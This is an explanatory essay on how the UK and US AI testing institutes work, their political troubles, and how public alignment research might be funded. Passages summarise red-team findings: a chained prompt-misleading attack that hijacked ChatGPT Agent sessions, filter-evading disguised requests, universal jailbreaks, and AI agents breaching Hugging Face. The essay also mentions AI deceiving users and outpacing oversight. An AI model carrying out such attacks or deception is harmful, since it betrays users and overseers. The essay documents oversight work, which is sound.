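| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

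The EU office's power to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge it by. The office can demand access and impose fines, but the law mostly covers models that companies already sell in Europe. AISI often sees a model earlier but can't force anyone to act on what it finds.

### What companies let the testers see

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also legally required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

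Companies have sometimes given the institutes extensive access. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had shared with AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that would not refuse requests, its internal policies and the private reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections on request. Switching them off helps because safeguards come in layers, and testers who can't get past the first layer can't find any weaknesses in the second.

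The company that develops a model decides how long the institutes can test it. The British and American institutes published their first joint reports in late 2024, on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each after the model's release. In both, they warned that they had tested for a limited period with limited resources and might have found more with more time.

Tests shortly before release come early enough to affect a model's safeguards but, like the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor experiments, late for more fundamental changes. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, gives an institute access to it for ten days in May and releases it in June. If the testers find a gap in a filter, engineers can fix it in a few days. But if the testers find that the model has learned to deceive its users, the company may have to repeat months of training while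 its rivals release their own models.

Neither institute can stop a release, but the US government as a whole has more influence than its testing center. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. It is unclear how much, if at all, the center's test results affect these decisions.

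### Fixes after testing

The best evidence that the institutes have changed what developers do comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. The US center also published a statement about the work that day.

The US center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with a method of misleading the model, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider take over the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

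AISI worked on the safeguards meant to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of its monitoring programs.

Anthropic had both institutes attack successive versions of the filters around its Claude models. It says they found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. In one case Anthropic decided that patching that trick would not be enough and restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack.

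AISI's own figures are consistent with this. In December 2025 it reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had taken about ten minutes of expert work on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, though two models are too few to show a trend. AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the science and technology department's latest annual report credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

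The companies and institutes that published these accounts had reason to make their cooperation look good, because the companies wanted to appear responsible and the institutes wanted to appear useful. But the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, some of them embarrassing, which makes them much better evidence than a general statement of support. They meet the decision test, which most of NIH's dealings with drug companies did not.

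It is harder to say what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own testers and hire outside ones, who would probably have found some of the same flaws. The ChatGPT Agent case is more persuasive evidence that the institutes made a difference, since someone had to keep working on flaws that seemed not to matter. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a company may not be able to get elsewhere. That knowledge is probably the main thing the institutes offer developers, and it gives them modest influence over firms, which need the test results.

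All of these were repairs to safeguards or software. It is much harder to find cases in which a company retrained a model or delayed a launch because of an institute's findings.

AISI also affects developers and other testers through Inspect, the free software it wrote for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, and whoever maintains it has some say over what people measure, much as NIST has some say over which ciphers people use. But a company that runs every test in Inspect can still ignore the results.

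### Releases that AISI did not see first

Companies have also released important models without showing them to AISI first. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute a model before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told Time that it had shared the model with AISI only after its release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google maintained that it had kept them, and AISI had no power to act in either case.

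A more serious interruption came from another government in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

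Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and made it available only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the Opus launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. American officials may have tested these models, but the British government had no early access to them.

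The administration then reversed course, and by 11 October developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction had become public only 17 days earlier, but three major models came out in the same week as the first reports. The episode showed that AISI's access depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

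Many Chinese models are released without AISI seeing them first. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So even if AISI helped a company build a perfect safeguard against misuse for hacking, a criminal could get similar abilities from an open model within months. The safeguard would still be worth having, since a few months may be enough to fix the software that criminals would attack.

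Outsiders can almost never tell whether a company has released a model against an institute's advice, because AISI does not certify models as safe and its private advice to companies usually stays private. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest thing to a public example. The US testers used publicly known methods to get around the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. By the time they reported this, Anthropic had been selling the model for four weeks. But the testers noted that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses, and they did not say that Anthropic should have waited.

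Testing can go wrong as well: in August 2026 AISI published a report on an incident in its own testing.

### The US center in 2026

The US center has changed leaders repeatedly in the past year. In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the center had also stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why.

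Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that the industry dislikes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets car safety standards and publishes crash-test results that buyers can look up, but if CAISI finds a problem with an AI model, only the company and some officials may ever know.

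Other people think the new arrangement could help. The center has only about an eighth of AISI's budget, and attention from the president could bring it prominence and money. This argument is reasonable, because an office deep inside the Commerce Department can produce excellent research that nobody with authority reads. In 2026, White House officials were deciding who could use the most powerful models. If the center's staff can tell those officials what a model is capable of, they might affect its release more than any published report would.

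Nobody outside the center could check its findings. Researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission who found faults had their greatest effect once their results reached newspapers and a public hearing. A center that reports privately to a president who wants American companies to stay ahead will find it hard to press bad news on him, and if he ignores the news, Congress won't know. The center's closeness to the president would be much less of a worry if it were still publishing.

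A bill in Congress would make the center harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, also wants to double the center's funding and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. He offered amendments to raise the funding further and to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

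A law establishing the center might help, since Lutnick cancelled Natcast's funding for lack of specific authorisation from Congress. But it would not necessarily protect the center's director from dismissal or require the center to publish anything.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. In November 2024 the minister Peter Kyle said that a law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. There was still no such law in September 2026, when a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. The White House interrupted AISI's access the same month.

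The events of that month are the best argument for legal powers. If the law had required models to be tested before they were sold in Britain, AISI would not have had to rely on anyone's goodwill. But it might not have got the models any sooner, because American companies caught between a British law and a White House request would probably have followed the White House and delayed their British launch. Britain would then have had no untested models on sale, but it would have had no early warning either. Such a law would work much better if several large markets adopted it together.

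There is also a case for leaving AISI as it is. OpenAI showed the institute its unfinished safeguards and its monitors' private reasoning, and a company might well share less with an agency that could fine it over the findings. AISI does not appear to want to be a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would rather help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

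One answer is to give a separate regulator the power to demand access and impose penalties, and to keep AISI as a laboratory that both the regulator and the companies consult. Companies would still have reason to be guarded, because AISI's findings might reach the regulator, but at least AISI's testers would not be imposing the fines themselves.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using government purchasing instead. AISI would help write requirements for firms that test AI systems, the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them, and the government would hire certified firms to check the AI used in places such as power stations. NIST's cipher standards spread in a similar way, through federal buyers and accredited laboratories. The plan would give AISI influence over developers that doesn't depend on early access, but only through the products they want to sell to the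 government. The risks that most worry AISI can arise inside a company before it sells anything.

AISI's independence is a related problem. It is part of a department that also promotes the AI industry, and it needs the companies' cooperation to work. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with building up AISI's research and with helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Holding both posts gave her a more direct route to a head of government than most scientists have, but it also made one person responsible both for finding faults in the technology and for helping the country profit from it. She has since become AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to a government taskforce.

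### The letter of 29 November

AISI's clearest intervention in politics was a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. They believed that AI's capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but again stressed their uncertainty.

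The institute, which helps companies improve their safety techniques, acknowledged that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. After quoting it, he added that AI building AI without humans seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a transcript published by one of the MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some press reports attributed this comment to the letter, which made the directors seem a little less doubtful than they were.

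The government responded on the same day. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- People should be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
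- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its help to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation.

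The letter probably added authority and urgency to an announcement that was already on its way. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and told the MPs that even people in the companies thought governments should intervene. A new cabinet committee and four international principles are also a lot to arrange in a day.

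Burnham called AISI "a global asset", quoted its scientists in Parliament and gave them the next piece of work. That is good evidence that the British government listens to AISI, and better than any the American center has for 2026. It is weaker evidence that AISI changed any of the ministers' decisions. There is better evidence that the institutes changed what developers did, since the companies themselves have described specific changes they made after the institutes' tests, but those changes were fairly small.

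Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, and said that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the companies were also worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. But he has indicated that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until there is a law, a company can choose not to send AISI its next model.

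## Who pays for a public alignment institute

A public alignment institute needs scientists, computing power and access to models, and whoever supplies these gets some say over its work. The money could come from yearly government budgets, voluntary contributions from companies, compulsory fees, payments countries owe under a treaty, or philanthropy.

| Source | Who sets the agenda | How steady it is | If payer and institute disagree |
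|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Ministers and legislators | Can change every year | The government can cut the money or replace the director |
| Company contributions | Often the companies | Lasts while companies see a benefit | A company can stop paying |
| Compulsory fees | A legislature or regulator | Steady in an established industry | Companies must pay, but can lobby for lower fees |
| Treaty shares | Member governments, by vote | Can last for decades | Other members can outvote a payer, which must give notice to leave |
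| Philanthropy | The donor and the institute together | One grant at a time | The donor can decline to renew |

The older programs offer some evidence on each way of funding an institute. At the AEC, Milton Shaw could cut reactor safety research to pay for the breeder reactor because one government budget funded both. SEMATECH's members paid dues and chose the research topics. Nuclear licence holders have to pay the NRC's fees even when they dislike its research, though Congress capped the annual fees in 2019. CERN's members pay according to national income and can't leave immediately. In the genome project, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding just as some Americans were calling for an end to federal funding. A fixed share of that project's budget also protected research on ethics but gave the researchers no power.

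### Two government budgets

ABC News reports that the US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is a small part even of NIST's spending on AI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress urge full funding for NIST, puts the agency's latest budget at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement.

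OpenAI's yearly revenue was running at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The center's budget as a share of that is:

$10 million ÷ $50,000 million = 0.0002, or 0.02%

At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in about an hour and three quarters. The $50 billion is an informal estimate extrapolated from a shorter period's sales, but even a large error would hardly affect the comparison.

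A testing center does not need a budget in proportion to the industry's revenue. NIST spent little on the contest that chose the AES encryption standard because outsiders did most of the work. An AI testing center would find it harder to rely on outsiders, because they usually can't get access to unreleased models.

Roll Call reports that the bill to put the center into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. One of the amendments that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew would have raised this to $100 million. Both figures are only authorisations, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money. OpenAI is in a different position from a nuclear operator, because taxpayers would cover the increase and the center cannot stop OpenAI from releasing anything.

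The British government plans further ahead. DSIT, the science and technology department, gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT's later research budget, which runs to 2029/30, set aside £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in all. That was a cut even before inflation. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent it over the same four years, its budget would average £90 million a year, or roughly $120 million.

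A four-year plan helps an institute hire people for projects that take longer than a year, but it does not bind the next chancellor. The October increase shows how easily a government can revise such a plan. Natcast lost its funding despite a signed agreement for up to $7.4 billion.

### Gifts in kind

The October package also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to spot outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines. The government is putting in £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Nominally, the two companies will supply up to two thirds of the lab's resources.

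Computing credits are worth less to the recipient than cash because they can't be used to hire a biologist or pay for a rival company's model. They also cost the giver less. If a company charges £10 for computing work that costs it £4, a gift of £100 million in credits costs it at most £40 million, and less if some of its computers would otherwise have stood idle.

Relying on donated model credits matters little for a vaccine laboratory, because its findings are unlikely to embarrass the donors. It would matter much more for an alignment institute. If its scientists could use two companies' models for free but had to pay for everyone else's, they would naturally run more experiments on the free ones. They might also worry that a harsh result would affect the next gift. Still, credits often come with early access to the best models, which an institute badly needs and can't buy, so refusing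 all credits would also hurt its work.

### The Alignment Project

Britain has tried mixing government, company and charitable money for alignment research. On 30 July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, a fund that makes grants to outside researchers, with £15 million. Its first backers included AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

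The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million at October's exchange rate) by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several more charities and investors had also joined.

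*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's application page, lists two main questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how to design systems that don't try. Academics, charities and companies anywhere could apply, even if they had never worked on AI.

Applicants had until 10 September 2025 to send a short expression of interest, and AISI planned to sift these within a week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal and budget, with a research sponsor assigned to help them. This probably made the fund more accessible to newcomers, such as a mathematician with a good idea and no knowledge of the field. It also let people working for the fund shape proposals before anyone judged them.

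Grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, chosen from more than 800 applications. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Some researchers could also get free computing, advice from AISI's alignment team, or investment from private backers who hope to sell the results.

Decisions were due by 19 November, but the government did not announce the grants until 20 February, when it said a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who narrowly missed out in 2025 and waited for the summer had no second round to apply to. Most of the 60 projects have had less than a year to produce anything, so it is too early to judge the research, but the funding has already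 been unsteady.

### What keeps the funders at a distance

The fund has some protection against influence from its company donors. AISI runs the selection, and OpenAI's fifth of the money is too small for the company to dictate terms. The fund also has an expert advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer.

The board has some ties to the industry. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. It would be hard to assemble a board that knew the field and had no such ties. But Kolter should presumably stay out of decisions on projects that might embarrass OpenAI.

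For-profit applicants have to accept additional terms that depend on the funders' requirements. These terms may be innocent, since charities often have legal reasons to restrict grants to businesses, but they give funders a way to influence for-profit applicants that they don't have with university researchers.

A company is most likely to influence a fund like this through the renewal of its contribution. OpenAI would not need to veto a proposal if AISI's staff knew that a fifth of the next round depended on the company's goodwill. The obvious remedy is to have companies commit money for several years in advance and pay it into a common pool, with no right to see applications or approve publications. Smaller contributions from more companies would also help.

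A fund of this size is unlikely to crowd out private research. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is about 0.015% of its yearly revenue, so the company has little reason to cut its own alignment work to pay for it. The contribution is also cheap publicity, but that would not make the research worse.

### Resolution

Philanthropy has since overtaken the Alignment Project in funding. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 as Sequent, is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding and sixteen times the US center's current annual budget.

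Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Resolution plans to have AI models do much of the theoretical work on alignment, with mathematicians and computer scientists directing and checking them. Its reason for doing this now is that the best models have recently become able to make real progress in theory. People can also check whether a proof is correct, whereas an experiment may only show that a model scores better on some test.

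Resolution says it might find evidence that alignment is hard. A company would find it awkward to publish that about its own product. The conditions on the $52 million concern staff and computers rather than findings, as they should.

The grant also came impressively fast, with six weeks between the first conversation with Coefficient Giving and confirmation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing grants that were, on average, less than 1% as large. However, a government has to give everyone a fair chance to apply for public money, while a philanthropist can simply back someone she trusts.

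Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, so a falling-out between the two could leave Resolution without funding. The public also has no vote on what Coefficient Giving supports. Resolution has said it wants to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

A philanthropy can pay for scrutiny that a company might find uncomfortable, because an investigator with enough money from elsewhere can afford to lose the company's business. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

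This independence may weaken as AI companies make more people rich. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next round of such giving, about $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares are trading 45% above the offering price. OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Donors whose fortunes consist of AI shares may sincerely want safer AI, but a finding that delayed a big release would cost them money. A crash would also shrink their giving, although it might reduce the companies' spending on safety at the same time.

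An endowment, as the Technology Policy Institute has proposed, would solve part of this. The donor gives a large sum permanently, and the institute spends the investment income. If it spends 4% of the endowment a year, it needs 25 times its yearly budget, so matching AISI's planned £60 million would take £1.5 billion. Nobody could then punish the institute for its results, but it would also be hard to correct if its managers spent twenty years on a mistaken idea.

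### Pay and people

In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000 a year. This is a lot for the British civil service but much less than leading AI companies pay. Resolution promises salaries well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, but admits that it can't match the shares companies give their staff.

Raising government pay would not be very expensive. An extra £100,000 a year for each of 100 scientists would cost £10 million, a sixth of AISI's planned budget. The political problem is harder, because ministers would have to defend paying a researcher far more than the prime minister. Even with higher pay, public bodies could not offer shares, which at a private firm might rise by 45% in a month.

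AISI lost a senior scientist when Irving left, but the field gained a well-funded new laboratory. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the government, and AISI has hired other people from both. These hires bring knowledge that AISI couldn't get otherwise. Staff can also leave for such companies, so a government scientist may be testing a future employer's model and be tempted to go easy on it. A waiting period before staff can join a company whose models they have tested would reduce that temptation, but it would make government jobs even less attractive. Moving to a nonprofit like Resolution is less worrying because it has no model to sell.

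Computing power is easier to buy than talent, provided the institute doesn't try to build a leading model. Resolution wants credits for AI models and enough chips for small and medium experiments, and it has ruled out large training runs. An institute that wanted to train leading models would be competing with Anthropic, which has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

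### A "CERN for AI"

Some people want a public institute to do exactly that. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes that companies and countries pool their resources in a single civilian project, which would eventually lead the world in AI. He worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. His plan has four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres together.
2. Speed up safety research together, and agree on a plan for going well beyond human intelligence.
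3. Carry out that plan while keeping AI aligned with human values.
4. Share the benefits around the world.

Brundage puts security first because thieves would otherwise steal whatever the partners achieved by pooling their knowledge. He thinks today's AI data centres are either big and insecure or small and secure. His strongest argument for a merger is that a project far ahead of everyone else would have time to stop and fix a safety problem. Several companies are now at similar levels, so any that stopped would fall behind.

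That argument depends on the project getting far ahead, which would require the leading companies to join or governments to hold them back. Brundage concedes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits companies' and countries' own interests. A merger would also leave the world with one research agenda. Webre warned about this at SEMATECH, even though its members kept their own laboratories. If the people running the project were reckless, nobody else would be strong enough to offer an alternative.

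Other proposals use the same name for different things, such as the single European research centre that Hoos and Irgens want. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a much smaller version with about €107 million. It is called RAISE, and it is a virtual institute that links existing researchers and computers.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that CERN is a poor fit for AI, and much of CERN's history supports him. CERN had no commercial rivals, so its founders never had to persuade a firm to give up a lead. Its duty to share its results is admirable in physics but would be dangerous if those results included a method of making weapons. CERN also plans its machines decades ahead, whereas AI companies replace their models several times a year.

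A budget like CERN's would also be too small, at least for Brundage's version. CERN's members pay it a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) compares Britain's entire package of about £600 million with the operating expenses of Anthropic alone, which were more than $12 billion last year. A budget like CERN's would pay for an excellent safety laboratory, but would cover only a small fraction of the leading AI developer's costs.

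If the G7 countries funded the institute by treaty and divided the cost by national income, the United States would pay roughly 60% and have one vote in seven. An administration that objected to Britain seeing American models first is unlikely to accept those terms. A treaty without the United States could still fund good research, but its members would have little authority over American companies.

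Smaller designs avoid most of these problems. Governments could turn the Alignment Project into a permanent joint fund, with each country committing its share for five years at a time. They could start with Brundage's first step, better protection against theft, which every company wants. Or they could share computing power. Since 2024 the United States has piloted the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computers and data they could not otherwise afford. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to make it permanent. These designs would not create a public rival to OpenAI, but a few willing countries could begin next year without a treaty.

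### A levy on developers

A compulsory levy would make developers pay without letting them choose the research. Britain introduced one for gambling companies in April 2025. The companies used to support research on gambling harm through donations, which critics said gave them too much influence. They now have to pay up to 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research, and a public research funder decides how to spend that share.

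AI companies could easily afford something similar. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from OpenAI and $81 million from Anthropic, based on Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $81 billion a year. The total of $131 million is thirteen times the US center's budget. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a charge of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, intended for people who lose out from AI rather than for alignment research. It would raise $1.5 billion a year on OpenAI's current revenue.

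How much a levy raises, and from whom, depends on what it taxes. A levy on profits would have raised nothing from a company like OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. A levy on revenue misses developers who give their models away. It also misses a company that uses an unreleased model only to build the next one, a use that worries AISI's directors more than most things a company sells. Revenue also needs to be defined, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its yearly figure.

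Companies would also contest the details. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok sued over how the European Commission had set the method for calculating the fee. In September 2025 an EU court ruled for them because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act, a mistake that better drafting can prevent.

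The most serious objection for any country except the United States is retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A British levy on American AI developers would invite the same response, even if the levy were tiny and paid only for research those developers could use.

A flat fee would be unfair because it would hurt a start-up far more than Google, as SEMATECH's minimum dues hurt small chipmakers, but exempting companies with revenue below, say, $1 billion would deal with that. Companies might also cut their own safety research and point to the levy as their contribution. With a levy of 0.1% of revenue, they would save very little by doing so, but at 3% the risk would be real, and a government might then have to credit a company's published research against its levy.

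A levy can also make an institute's funding depend on how well the industry is doing. OpenAI's revenue, for example, has been flat for two months and is about 20% below the company's targets. The NRC avoids this problem because Congress sets its budget first and the agency then divides the cost among licence holders, so a bad year for one utility doesn't shrink the research program. An AI levy could work the same way, with each developer's share based on the computing power it uses for training. Developers would owe the levy even before they had sold anything, as reactor builders would have under a fee on construction permits in the 1960s. But to collect it, a government would need to know how much computing power each company uses, which companies keep secret.
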